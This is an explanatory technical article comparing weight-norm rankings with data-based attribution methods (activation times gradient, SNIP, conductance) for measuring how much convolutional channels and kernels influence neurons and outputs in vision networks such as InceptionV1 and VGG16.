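# Filter weight norms as a measure of influence in vision networks

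## Convolution weights, channel norms and what influence means

A convolutional neural network processes images, or other data laid out on a grid, by passing them through layers. Each layer computes a new stack of grids from the stack below it, using weights, which are numbers the network has learned from examples. Researchers who want to know how such a network recognises a car often start with one neuron deep inside it and ask which neurons in the layer below drive it. There can be hundreds of candidates, so a common shortcut is to reduce the weights on each connection to a single number, their norm, and keep the connections with the largest norms. This requires no images and very little computing time. Whether it finds the most influential connections depends on how a convolutional layer works and on what "influence" means, since the literature uses the word in at least three ways.

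### Inside a convolutional layer

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, called channels, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer turns its input channels into a new set of output channels, also called feature maps, or units or neurons when researchers study their behaviour. A neuron in this sense covers a whole grid, because the layer tests for the same pattern at every position. *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* (2025) attributes this design to the principles of local connectivity (each output value depends only on a small patch of the input) and weight sharing (the same weights apply at every location).

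A convolutional layer's weights are arranged in small grids called kernels, often 3×3. Dumoulin and Visin (2016) describe the procedure in *A guide to convolution arithmetic for deep learning*. The kernel slides across an input channel. At each position, the layer multiplies each weight by the number beneath it and writes the sum of the products into a new grid. To form one output channel, the layer applies a separate kernel to each input channel and adds the resulting grids element by element. Their example has two input channels and three output channels, which requires six kernels, or 54 weights at 3×3. The kernels that feed one output channel make up its filter, so this example has three filters of two kernels each.

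Strictly speaking, this operation is cross-correlation, since a true convolution flips the kernel first. PyTorch, a widely used programming library, calls its convolutional layer *Conv2d*, although the layer's formula uses cross-correlation. Dumoulin and Visin point out that the distinction doesn't matter when the network learns the kernel. It doesn't affect the norm either, because flipping a kernel only rearranges its weights.

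Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) warn in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* that authors sometimes use "kernel" and "filter" interchangeably, and TensorFlow's documentation calls a layer's entire weight array a "filter / kernel tensor". The array's four axes are, in order, height, width, input channels and output channels. As Voss, Cammarata and colleagues (2021) explain in *Visualizing Weights*, fixing the input channel and the output channel leaves a two-dimensional grid, which is one kernel. Fixing only the output channel leaves a filter.

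For output channel *j* at position *p*, the layer computes

$$z_j(p) = b_j + \sum_i c_{ij}(p), \qquad c_{ij}(p) = \sum_u K_{ij}(u)\, a_i(p+u)$$

Here $a_i$ is the grid of activations in input channel *i*, $K_{ij}$ is the kernel linking it to output channel *j*, and *u* runs over the cells of the kernel. The bias $b_j$ is a learned constant. The neuron's pre-activation is $z_j$, and each term $c_{ij}$ is input channel *i*'s contribution to it. A non-linear step follows, usually the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(*z*, 0), which keeps positive values and sets negative ones to zero.

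A ReLU never outputs a negative number, so the sign of a weight in the next layer determines whether the earlier neuron raises or lowers the later neuron's input. In *Zoom In*, an essay on reading mechanisms from the weights of vision networks, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) borrow terms from neuroscience and say that the earlier neuron excites the later one through a positive weight and inhibits it through a negative one. In one of their examples, a 5×5 set of weights connects an early curve detector to a more sophisticated one for the same orientation, and the strong positive weights lie along the shape of the curve.

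### Kernel norms and filter norms

A norm measures the overall size of a set of numbers. The L1 norm adds up their absolute values. The L2 norm squares them, adds the squares and takes the square root. Take this kernel, made up for the purpose:

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}2&0&-2\\2&1&-2\\2&0&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

Six of its weights have size 2 and one has size 1, so its L1 norm is 13. Its L2 norm is √(6·4 + 1) = √25 = 5.

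A kernel with a single weight of 5 in the centre and zeros elsewhere has the same L2 norm as *K*, 5, though its L1 norm is also only 5. The two kernels behave quite differently. On a patch where every activation is 1, *K* contributes 1 and the single-weight kernel contributes 5. On a patch with ones down the left column and zeros elsewhere, *K* contributes 6 and the single-weight kernel contributes 0. If the ones are in the right column instead, *K* contributes −6. The L2 norm is 5 in every case because it doesn't depend on the input or on the arrangement and signs of the weights, which made the curve example legible.

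So far this is the norm of one kernel. One can also take the norm of a whole filter, and the two quantities answer different questions. The kernel norm, in this account always L2, serves to rank the input channels of a given neuron. The filter norm, L1 or L2, serves to rank the neurons of a layer against each other. With L2 throughout, the square of a filter norm is the sum of the squares of its kernel norms. A layer with two input channels, A and B, and three output channels, P, Q and R, might look like this:

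| Output channel | Kernel norm from A | Kernel norm from B | Filter norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Q | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| R | 12 | 5 | 13 |

Each row ranks the inputs of one neuron, with B ahead of A for P and Q, and A ahead of B for R. The last column ranks the neurons, with R first, then Q, then P. The table omits the filter norms of A and B because they belong to the layer below. Every channel has one filter norm, computed from its incoming weights, and a separate kernel norm for each neuron it feeds, computed from its outgoing weights to that neuron. A channel can easily have a high filter norm and a low kernel norm, or the reverse.

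Both kernel norms and filter norms are in use. Voss and colleagues choose among kernels by picking out the input channels with high-magnitude weights to the neuron they want to understand. Hamblin and colleagues also score kernels, using the mean absolute weight (the L1 norm divided by the number of weights) as a baseline for more elaborate methods. Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, score filters instead. To make networks smaller and faster, they sorted the filters in each layer by L1 norm and deleted those with the smallest norms, together with their feature maps and the kernels in the next layer that read from those maps. They reasoned that filters with small weights tend to produce weak activations compared with the rest of the layer. They saw no noticeable difference in practice between L1 and L2 for choosing filters. But a filter's norm combines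 the weights of many kernels, so this result need not hold for a single kernel with nine weights, as the example above suggests.

The two norms also fail in different ways. If the activations in A are typically ten times as large as those in B, A will usually contribute more to P than B does, so ranking them by kernel norm puts them in the wrong order. The filter norm can change even when the network's output does not. If we multiply P's weights and bias by ten and a later step divides the result by ten, the network computes the same thing as before, but P's filter norm rises from 5 to 50 and P moves from last place to first. This rescaling does not change the order of A and B as inputs to P.

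### The batch normalisation formula

Many vision networks contain just such a later step. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that standardises each channel, with the aim of making training faster and more stable. They placed it between the convolution and the non-linearity. Once training is over, it computes

$$y = \gamma\,\frac{x - \mathrm{E}[x]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}[x] + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

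where *x* is the value that the convolution puts out for a channel at some position and *y* is what goes into the ReLU. E[*x*] and Var[*x*] are the mean and variance of that channel over images and positions. During training the layer computes them afresh from each small batch of images. At inference, when the network is simply in use, they are fixed estimates for the training data as a whole, so the output for one image no longer depends on which other images happen to be in the batch. The constant ε is there for numerical stability. The scale γ and the shift β are learned, with one pair per channel.

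Subtracting the mean cancels any constant the convolution added, so the bias $b_j$ becomes redundant and β takes over its role. Since everything in the formula apart from *x* is fixed at inference, the layer multiplies each channel by γ/√(Var[*x*] + ε) and adds a constant. The multiplier is the same for all the kernels in one filter but differs from filter to filter, so it can change a ranking of filters without changing the order of a single neuron's inputs.

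### Influence on what, and over which images

A channel's influence depends on the target being considered. The target may be the next neuron, in which case the contribution $c_{ij}$ measures influence directly, up to the ReLU. If A adds 6 to a pre-activation that would otherwise be −10, the neuron still outputs zero, and A has changed nothing downstream on that input. Hamblin and colleagues use a neuron's activations as the target, and that neuron can be several layers above the kernels they score. They delete kernels and then correlate the neuron's new activations with the original ones across 2,000 images. Correlation doesn't measure changes in overall scale, so a deletion that halved every activation would count as harmless.

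Influence can also mean an effect on the network's output, such as the score for one class. A channel may strongly affect the next neuron even if that neuron has little effect on the class score. In *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) require a "quantity of interest" to be named before influence is measured. For VGG16, a standard image classifier, they used the score for "sports car" minus the score for "convertible". In most of their example images, the channel with the most influence on that difference picked out the top of the car. A channel that raised both scores equally would have no influence on the difference, but it would have a large influence on either score alone.

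How strongly a unit activates is not a reliable measure of its influence on a prediction. Leino and colleagues kept only a few units in one layer of VGG16 and tested how many images of a class the network still recognised. The full network recognised 14% of the chainsaw images. A version that kept the units with the strongest influence on the class recognised 71%, while the best version that kept the most active units recognised 21%. The layer was fully connected rather than convolutional, but a channel can also be very active and contribute little to the prediction.

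The remaining sense of influence is an effect on accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly. Li and colleagues meant this sense when they set out to remove filters with a small effect on accuracy. Accuracy is a coarse measure that can miss changes in the output. If deleting a channel lowers the correct class's score from 9 to 7 and the next-highest score is 3, the network still classifies the image correctly. Accuracy also pools all the classes, and a kernel that matters greatly to the network's overall task may be irrelevant to a particular neuron. Hamblin and colleagues expect fewer kernels in a layer to matter for computing a given feature than for the network's training objective.

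Then there is the choice of images. Leino and colleagues build it into their definition. Writing *g* for the quantity of interest, $a_j$ for the activation of unit *j* and *P* for a distribution of images, they define influence as

$$\chi_j = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\frac{\partial g}{\partial a_j}\right]$$

that is, the rate at which *g* changes as the unit's activation changes, averaged over *P*. The distribution can be a single image, all images of cats or an entire dataset, and the answers can differ. A channel that responds only to dogs may be decisive for a photograph of a dog and look negligible in an average over a thousand classes. Signs matter as well. If a channel's effect is +1 on half the images and −1 on the other half, the average is zero. Hamblin and colleagues take absolute values for each image before they add the images up, and on their kind of score the same channel would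 rank as important.

Experiments can partly show how much the averaging loses. Leino and colleagues switched off units of VGG16 in order of influence, using either a separate ranking for each image or a ranking averaged over the class. Across five randomly chosen classes, the two orders lowered the class score almost equally fast, so the class average worked nearly as well as the individual rankings. The class average did not work as well for pixels. The result supports averaging within a class in one late layer, but it doesn't show what happens when averaging over everything.

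Computing a weight norm doesn't require choosing images, because the weights are the same for every image. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), on vision transformers (a newer type of image network), still treats this as an advantage. It contrasts the computation needed for attribution across a whole dataset with reading a graph of concepts from weights that do not vary with the input.

Attribution estimates influence on a chosen quantity from activations and gradients on actual inputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro, 2026) describes a version called attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient of the quantity with respect to an activation by the difference in that activation between two inputs.

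Ablation means removing or replacing a channel or a connection and measuring what changes. According to Cirillo and colleagues, the usual replacements are zero, the average activation over a dataset, and the activation from a different input.

Unlike the norm, both methods require images, runs of the network and a decision about what to measure. When does a ranking by norm agree with a ranking by influence?

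## The case for ranking connections by weight norm

The circuits thread, a series of short articles that the online journal Distill began publishing in 2020, relied on kernel norms throughout. A circuit here is a subset of neurons and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of some behaviour. The authors worked mainly on InceptionV1, an image classifier with around 10,000 neurons trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They wanted to understand each neuron and the connections between neurons.

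Their diagrams cover the first five layers, which hold 1,056 neurons. Each diagram shows a neuron, the units in the previous layer with the strongest weights to it by L2 norm, and the weights themselves. Each unit appears as its feature visualisation, a synthetic image optimised to activate that unit as strongly as possible. Clicking on a neuron opens two longer lists, one of the 50 units in the previous layer to which it is most connected and one of the 50 in the next.

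Some of these connections run through two sets of weights. In parts of InceptionV1, a 1×1 convolution reduces the channels to a small number before a larger convolution. The authors usually multiplied the two sets of weights together, ignoring the ReLU in between, and treated the product (the expanded weights) as a single kernel.

### Reasons to start from the weights

The first reason to rank connections by norm is that there are too many for anyone to look at them all. Mixed3a has 256 channels and the next layer, mixed3b, has 480, which makes 122,880 pairs of channels, each with its own grid of weights. We need a rule for choosing which to examine, and ranking by norm is one. A list of 50 inputs to a neuron in mixed3b covers about a fifth of the channels in mixed3a.

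A rule could also choose connections by activations, gradients or the effects of deletion. The argument for using weights is that the network computes with them. *Visualizing Weights* compares the weights of a trained network to the instructions in a compiled computer program, and understanding the network to reverse engineering. The article also compares artificial networks with brains. A brain's connectome shows which neurons connect to which, but not whether a connection excites or inhibits, or by how much. Researchers have that information for an artificial network from the start.

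Since the weights are the same for every input, they also cover inputs that nobody thought to test. One curve-detecting neuron in mixed3b fires in only about 11% of cases across the dataset, and strong firing is far rarer. Many of the images that activate it most strongly are photographs of clocks, so someone who looked only at those images might conclude that it detects clocks. If the neuron had a second trigger that was missing from the test images, no measurement on those images would find it, but a large weight from an unexpected channel would still appear in the ranking. Olah and colleagues checked the curve detectors' weights in this way and saw nothing that suggested a second cause of firing, although they could not explain many of the smaller weights.

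Inhibition gives an even stronger argument. Mixed3a contains neurons that respond to black-and-white image regions. Almost all the large weights into one of these neurons are negative and come from colour detectors, so it fires when none of them do. On the greyscale images that excite the neuron most, the colour detectors contribute nothing, and a ranking of contributions on those images would leave out the inputs that make it selective for black and white. The weight norm ignores sign, so it ranks a strong inhibitory connection as high as an equally strong excitatory one. Measuring contributions over a mixed set of images would also reveal the inhibition, but researchers would have to think to include colourful images when studying a black-and-white detector.

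A fixed rule also limits cherry-picking. Anyone with the network's weights can compute the same 50 inputs in the same order, and the researcher has no images to select. The Distill authors offered their clickable lists partly for readers who suspected them of showing only the connections that fitted their story. The authors still chose which neurons to write about, however.

### What researchers found by reading large weights

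These arguments are weak unless the connections with the largest norms make sense. The high-low frequency detectors are good evidence that they do, because nobody had predicted these neurons. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes fifteen neurons in mixed3a that fire when one side of their field of view has fine detail (high spatial frequency) and the other side is smooth or blurred (low frequency). A typical case is a sharp object against an out-of-focus background.

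For one of these neurons, number 110, most of the weights from the earlier layer conv2d2 are either positive on the left and negative on the right, or the reverse. The other detectors' weights are divided in the same way, but in different orientations. The authors were surprised that the strongest weights of all the detectors come from the same two clusters of input neurons. One cluster responds to generally high-frequency textures and the other to generally low-frequency ones. Each detector therefore combines the same two kinds of input in a different spatial arrangement.

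The article checks this grouping with non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a large table of numbers with a few components. Each component consists of a list of input channels with non-negative loadings and a spatial pattern that can be positive or negative. Two components are enough to recover the clusters. The article then measures how strongly each component responds to synthetic images of a single frequency, rotated to different orientations. One responds to high frequencies and the other to low ones, mostly regardless of orientation. This second check matters more than the first because it uses activations and could have contradicted what the weights suggested. The article also reports similar pairs of components in AlexNet, InceptionV3 and ResNetV2-50.

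The components may come out so cleanly in InceptionV1 partly because the squeeze to a few channels between conv2d2 and mixed3a resembles a factorisation, although the authors recovered similar components in networks without it. Ranking by norm can also select a connection for study without showing its role. One input, conv2d2 181, already detects a contrast between textures. The authors expected its weights to one of the detectors to form a positive stripe down the middle, but found that it contributed like an ordinary high-frequency unit.

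The article also ranks the outgoing connections of the high-low frequency detectors. Of the 20 neurons in mixed3b with the highest L2 norm of weights across all these detectors, eight take part in detecting boundaries. This fits the idea that a change from sharp to blurred helps the network find the edge of an object. But it is hard to judge how remarkable this count is without knowing what share of the whole layer detects boundaries.

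The curve detectors, ten neurons in mixed3b that are each tuned to curves of a different orientation, allowed a more demanding test. Early curve detectors in similar orientations excite each neuron, and those in opposing orientations inhibit it. The pattern of weights rotates with the neuron's preferred orientation. If this description is right, it should be possible to build a curve detector from it.

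In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) set the weights of curve detectors by hand. Rohin Shah, who summarised the work for the Alignment Newsletter, reports that one author did this without looking at the original network, and that the result has around 50,000 parameters. This is less laborious than it sounds, because the neurons come in families of rotated copies and one description covers a whole family. According to Olah's (2020) slides, *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, a small Python program filled in the weights for hundreds of neurons over five layers. Edge detectors feed line detectors, line detectors feed early curve detectors, and both line and early curve detectors feed the final curve detectors. Cammarata and colleagues then showed artificial curves to both the hand-built and the natural neurons. The hand-built neurons approximated the natural ones across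 a range of radii and orientations.

This is strong evidence that the authors understood how InceptionV1 detects curves, but weaker evidence for the L2 ranking. The experiment shows that a mechanism read mainly from large weights is enough to detect curves drawn on a computer. Shah notes that the hand-built detectors, unlike the originals, were not robust to colours and textures. That robustness must come from something in the learned weights that the copy lacks, and some of the missing connections may well be small.

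Olah and colleagues argue that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of changing its weights. Olah's slides give an example from a later part of the network, where separate pathways handle left-facing and right-facing heads. Removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals facing right. This confirms what the neuron is for, but because the edit removes the whole neuron, it can't show whether the norm ranked that neuron's connections correctly.

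### When the norm gives the right order

The examples show that connections with large norms can be meaningful. A short calculation gives the conditions under which these connections must also make the largest contributions.

Take one input channel and one neuron in the next layer. Let **x** be the patch of the channel's activations that the kernel covers at a random position in a random image, written as a list of numbers (nine of them for a 3×3 kernel), and let **w** be the kernel's weights in the same order. The contribution is the product **w**·**x**. Its average over images and positions is a constant, which the neuron's bias could supply just as well. What makes the neuron respond differently to different images is the variation around that average, so the variance is a reasonable measure of how much the channel contributes. With μ for the mean of **x**,

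$$\mathrm{Var}(w\cdot x)=\mathbb{E}\big[(w\cdot(x-\mu))^2\big]=w^\top\,\mathbb{E}\big[(x-\mu)(x-\mu)^\top\big]\,w=w^\top\Sigma w$$

Σ is the covariance matrix of the patch. Its diagonal holds the variance of each patch entry, and the other cells hold the covariance between each pair.

Suppose that the entries are uncorrelated and all have the same variance σ². Then Σ is σ² times the identity matrix, and

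$$\mathrm{Var}(w\cdot x)=\sigma^2\|w\|^2$$

The standard deviation of the contribution is σ‖**w**‖, the typical variation in the channel's activations multiplied by the kernel norm. If σ is also the same for every input channel, ranking the channels by norm is the same as ranking them by the size of their contributions. The formula uses the L2 norm, which is a reason to prefer it to the L1 norm for kernels.

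For the ranking to be right, activations within a patch must be uncorrelated with equal variance, and different channels must have the same σ. The first requirement doesn't apply to a 1×1 convolution, such as InceptionV1's second layer, conv2d1, because the patch has only one entry. Each connection in that layer is a single weight whose norm is its absolute value, so the ranking is right whenever the channels have the same σ.

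Larger kernels rarely meet the first requirement exactly. Neighbouring activations come from overlapping regions of the image, so they tend to rise and fall together. The eigenvalues of Σ limit how much damage this can do. If λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest, then for any kernel

$$\lambda_{\min}\|w\|^2\;\le\;w^\top\Sigma w\;\le\;\lambda_{\max}\|w\|^2$$

For two channels A and B, it follows that A certainly has the larger contribution if

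$$\frac{\|w_A\|}{\|w_B\|}>\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma_B)}{\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma_A)}}$$

A simple model shows how big the gap has to be. Suppose every pair of entries in a 3×3 patch has the same correlation ρ and both channels have the same σ. The largest eigenvalue is then σ²(1 + 8ρ) and the smallest is σ²(1 − ρ).

| Correlation ρ between entries | Ratio of norms beyond which the order is certain |
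|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.9 | 9.1 |

If the activations of B vary twice as much as those of A, the required ratios double.

These worst cases occur when B's kernel has nine equal weights, so that correlated inputs add up, and A's weights sum to zero, so that the inputs largely cancel. For example, when ρ = 0.5 and the L2 norm is 5, a kernel with nine equal weights gives a contribution with a standard deviation of 11.2σ. A kernel with a single weight of 5 in the centre gives 5σ, and the earlier kernel *K*, with its positive left column and negative right column, gives 3.6σ. All three tie when ranked by norm. But the contributions of two kernels that both detect a vertical edge would differ much less than those of *K* and a uniform kernel.

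If one kernel is a multiple of another and the two channels have the same Σ, the norm orders them correctly no matter how strong the correlations are. Multiplying a kernel by *c* multiplies both its norm and the standard deviation of its contribution by the absolute value of *c*, so the sign of *c* doesn't matter. The high-low frequency detectors come close to this case. Within each cluster the kernels follow roughly the same spatial pattern, and the patterns of the two clusters are nearly negatives of each other. Ranking the main inputs of such a neuron by norm is therefore safer than the table suggests, provided that high-frequency and low-frequency channels have similar statistics.

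The calculation also indicates that a norm ranking is more reliable for choosing a few connections to draw in a diagram than for deciding exactly where a circuit ends. A connection with a norm twenty times that of another will almost always contribute more, unless the channels have very different scales. But if the 50th and 51st connections on a list have nearly equal norms, their order isn't a reliable guide to which contributes more.

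### Incoming lists, outgoing lists and the missing normalisation

The two lists of 50 in the Distill diagrams depend on different assumptions. The list of inputs compares channels that feed the same neuron. Their contributions are added together, so they are directly comparable, but the channels may have different values of σ.

In the list of outputs, by contrast, one channel feeds many neurons, so σ is the same for all of them and doesn't affect the ranking. But the neurons may operate on very different scales. A contribution with a standard deviation of 10 matters a lot to a neuron whose pre-activation has a standard deviation of 20, and hardly at all to one whose pre-activation has a standard deviation of 500. This objection applies to the count of boundary detectors among the 20 neurons with the largest weights from high-low frequency detectors.

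InceptionV1 predates batch normalisation, so the weights in the diagrams come straight from the convolutions. This makes the network easier to interpret, because there is no separate multiplier for each filter that could reorder the list of outputs.

No layer in InceptionV1 standardises each channel over the dataset. The curve neuron that responds to clocks has an average pre-activation of about −200, which batch normalisation would have brought to zero before adding the learned shift. The network does have local response normalisation, which divides each activation by a quantity computed from nearby channels at the same position. This dampens activations where those channels are very active, but it doesn't give every channel the same standard deviation. Equal scales are therefore an assumption that one would have to check on images.

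### Small weights and neurons with several meanings

*Visualizing Weights* does not claim that only the largest weights matter, and Distill described the thread it belongs to as early-stage exploratory research. The article says "We don't know" how much is hidden in the long tail of small weights, and suggests that they could matter in important and subtle ways. Networks trained to have few connections might make the problem easier, but the article calls it speculative to draw conclusions from them about ordinary networks.

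Part of the worry comes from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues describe one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. They point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single connection stands for 25 relationships that can't be considered separately. The connection would have one norm for all 25, so a large norm could reflect a relationship unrelated to the behaviour under study.

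In one layer of InceptionV1, a neuron detects cars by looking for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that seem to be mainly dog detectors. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it lets the network represent more features than it has neurons. A feature spread out like this may reach a later neuron through many moderate connections, none of which ranks near the top by weight norm.

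According to Olah's slides, researchers have to understand the neurons correctly before they can understand the weights between them. In 2020 he estimated that the group understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, with around 80% coverage in the early layers. The successful examples come from those early layers, where the method had the best chance of working.

Even there, the individual neurons didn't account for every feature. The curve detectors in mixed3b leave gaps in the orientations they cover. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers. These are small networks that express a layer's activations as combinations of learned features, with only a few active at a time. The autoencoders revealed additional curve detectors that filled some of the gaps, and they split some polysemantic neurons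 into parts with clearer meanings. This doesn't make the original curve circuit wrong, but a ranking of connections between individual neurons has no separate entry for a curve detector that exists only as a combination of neurons.

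## The case for measuring influence on data with attribution

A kernel can have large weights and still contribute nothing, because its input channel may be zero on every image of interest. Even a large contribution has little or no further effect if the next neuron's ReLU outputs zero or if later layers barely use that neuron. Researchers who favour attribution conclude that a weight influences a target only through the activations it multiplies and the path from there to the target, so they measure both on actual images.

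Hamblin and colleagues illustrate this with a connection that has a large weight but reaches the target only through another connection with a tiny weight. Ranking by magnitude would keep the first connection, but its gradient-based score is small because the target's gradient reaches it only through the tiny weight.

### From contributions to gradients

The simplest measure on data is the mean absolute contribution of channel *i* to neuron *j*, averaged over images *x* and positions *p*:

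$$M_{ij}=\mathbb{E}_{x,p}\,|c_{ij}(p)|$$

This measure requires only forward passes through the network. It accounts for the channel's activation scale and the correlations between neighbouring activations, whereas using the norm requires assumptions about both. Unlike the variance of the contribution, it also credits a channel for a constant contribution, unless we subtract the channel's average first.

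For a target several layers up, we need to know how much the target would change without the contribution. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*, derived an estimate from a Taylor expansion. If *h* is an activation and *f* is the target, then

$$f(0)\approx f(h)-h\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h},\qquad\text{so}\qquad |f(h)-f(0)|\approx\left|h\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}\right|$$

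The estimate is activation times gradient, which leaves out a remainder of *h*²/2 times the second derivative at some point between 0 and *h*. Molchanov and colleagues neglected the remainder mainly because it takes a lot of computation, and argued that ReLUs tend to keep it small. They estimated the change in the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Estimating this for all 4,224 feature maps in VGG-16 takes one forward and one backward pass per batch of images, whereas removing each map in turn takes 4,224 evaluations of the network on a dataset.

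Hamblin and colleagues apply the same idea to kernels and call the score ActGrad. With *N* positions in the output grid, the score on one image is

$$S_{ij}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_p\left|c_{ij}(p)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial c_{ij}(p)}\right|$$

and they add up the scores over images. Molchanov and colleagues average over positions before they take the absolute value, so a feature map that raises the loss at one position and lowers it equally at another scores zero. They can't do without absolute values altogether. Once training has converged, the gradient of the loss averages out to roughly zero over the data, and a signed average would be close to zero for every channel.

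The gradient has a limited effect on how we rank the inputs of a single neuron. The neuron sums its inputs' contributions, so at any one position the gradient of the target with respect to each contribution is the same. The gradient therefore can't reorder the inputs at that position, and only determines how much each position and each image counts in the average. If the target is the neuron's own pre-activation, summed over positions, the gradient is 1 everywhere and ActGrad equals the mean absolute contribution.

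### Three inputs and three different rankings

Suppose a neuron has no bias and three input channels, A, B and C, whose 1×1 kernels have weights 4, 1 and −3. The target is the neuron's output after the ReLU. On one image, the activations of A, B and C are 0.5, 8 and 0, so the pre-activation is 2 + 8 + 0 = 10. On another, the activations are 0.5, 0 and 4, so the pre-activation is 2 + 0 − 12 = −10 and the neuron outputs zero. The gradient of the target with respect to each channel's contribution is 1 on the first image and 0 on the second.

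| Channel | Kernel norm | Contributions on the two images | Mean absolute contribution | Mean activation × gradient | Mean effect of removal on the output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 2, 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 8, 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3 | 0, −12 | 6 | 0 | 1 |

The kernel norm ranks A first and B last. Activation times gradient ranks B first, and removal confirms this, since the output on the first image falls from 10 to 2 without B. But activation times gradient wrongly gives C a score of zero. Removing C would raise the pre-activation on the second image from −10 to 2, and the neuron would fire. The gradient doesn't capture this because it measures the effect of a very small change, which would leave the pre-activation below zero.

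The mean absolute contribution errs in the other direction, by overstating C's influence. It ranks C first because it counts all 12 units of inhibition, although 2 would have been enough to keep the neuron silent. C has the same role here as the colour detectors that inhibit the black-and-white neurons in InceptionV1.

### Weight times gradient, once or in steps

Lee, Ajanthan and Torr (2018), in *SNIP*, reached a similar score from the weights. They multiply each weight *w* by a switch *m*, which is 1 when the connection is present and 0 when it is gone. Measuring the exact effect of every switch would take one evaluation per connection, often millions. They let the switch vary continuously instead and take the derivative of the loss *L* at *m* = 1:

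$$\left.\frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\right|_{m=1}=w\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

A connection's score is the absolute value of *w* ∂*L*/∂*w*, which gives the effect of shrinking the weight by a small percentage. The plain gradient ∂*L*/∂*w* instead gives the effect of adding a small amount to the weight. Lee and colleagues object to ranking connections by weight magnitude because the ranking depends on the scale of the weights, which different normalisation layers affect differently.

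Hamblin and colleagues adapt SNIP to kernels by averaging |*w* ∂*f*/∂*w*| over the weights of each one. The result is closely related to ActGrad. From the formula for a contribution it follows that

$$\sum_u K_{ij}(u)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial K_{ij}(u)}=\sum_p c_{ij}(p)\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial c_{ij}(p)}$$

so on any image the two methods start from the same total for each kernel. ActGrad takes absolute values position by position, and SNIP takes them weight by weight. We should therefore expect their rankings to be similar.

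Both score a kernel as if the rest of the network stayed in place, which is a poor assumption when we are about to remove most of the network. Suppose two inputs of 0.9 feed a unit whose output can't exceed 1. The unit is already at its maximum, so a small change in either input has no effect and both score zero. If we delete both, the output falls from 1 to 0. If we delete one and recompute, the gradient for the remaining input is 1 and its score is 0.9.

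de Jorge, Sanyal and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Skeletonization*, therefore prune in steps and recompute the scores after each. Their method, FORCE, removes a roughly constant fraction of the remaining weights each time. To get from 10,000 connections to 10 in ten steps, it would remove about half at every step. A removed weight can return later, because FORCE remembers its value and still computes a gradient for it.

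On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, de Jorge and colleagues found that one-shot SNIP often did worse than random deletion when more than about 95% of the weights were removed. FORCE could remove up to 99.5% and leave a trainable network. But like Lee and colleagues, they pruned before training and measured accuracy afterwards, so SNIP might not fail in the same way on a trained network whose weights stay fixed. Hamblin and colleagues also point out that when FORCE is used to preserve a feature, errors may build up because each step approximates a network that is already an approximation.

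### Integrated gradients and conductance

Recomputing doesn't correct a unit's score if its effect is saturated from the start and there is no competing unit to delete. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives the example of a small network that computes *y* = 2*x* and then *z* = min(*y*, 1). At *x* = 1, *z* is at its maximum and its gradient with respect to *y* is zero. Activation times gradient therefore gives *y* a score of zero, although *z* depends entirely on *y*.

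Their remedy builds on integrated gradients, a method for scoring pixels. It starts from a baseline input *x*′, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the actual image *x*, and accumulates the gradient on the way. For pixel *i* and network output *F*,

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Conductance uses the chain rule to find how much of this total flows through a hidden unit *y*:

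$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x)=\sum_i(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F(x'+\alpha(x-x'))}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, ∂*z*/∂*y* is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, while ∂*y*/∂*x* is 2 throughout. The conductance of *y* is therefore 2 × ½ = 1, which is the whole of *z*. In general, the conductances of a layer add up to the output on the image minus the output on the baseline. A channel's score is the sum of the conductances at its positions.

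Dhamdhere and colleagues also argue that activation times gradient can overestimate a unit's influence. If the next step is max(*y* − 1, 0) and *y* is 1.1, the output is 0.1, but activation times gradient is 1.1. Conductance from a baseline of 0 gives 0.1, which is also how much the output would fall if *y* were set to 0.

Conductance in its original form took so much computation that Dhamdhere and colleagues limited one of their tests to 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, then proved that total conductance equals integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path its activations take as the image changes. Total conductance can therefore be computed with standard gradient operations.

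In the 100-image test, Dhamdhere and colleagues switched off influential filters of an Inception network one at a time and recorded the drop in the score for the predicted label. The drop had a correlation of 0.79 with conductance, 0.07 with activation alone, and 0.92 with activation times gradient. They regard the lead of activation times gradient as partly an artefact, since deleting one filter at a time is close to computing a discrete gradient. That view is reasonable if we want a general measure of importance. For someone who only wants to know the effect of removing a single channel, activation times gradient did better and takes less compute.

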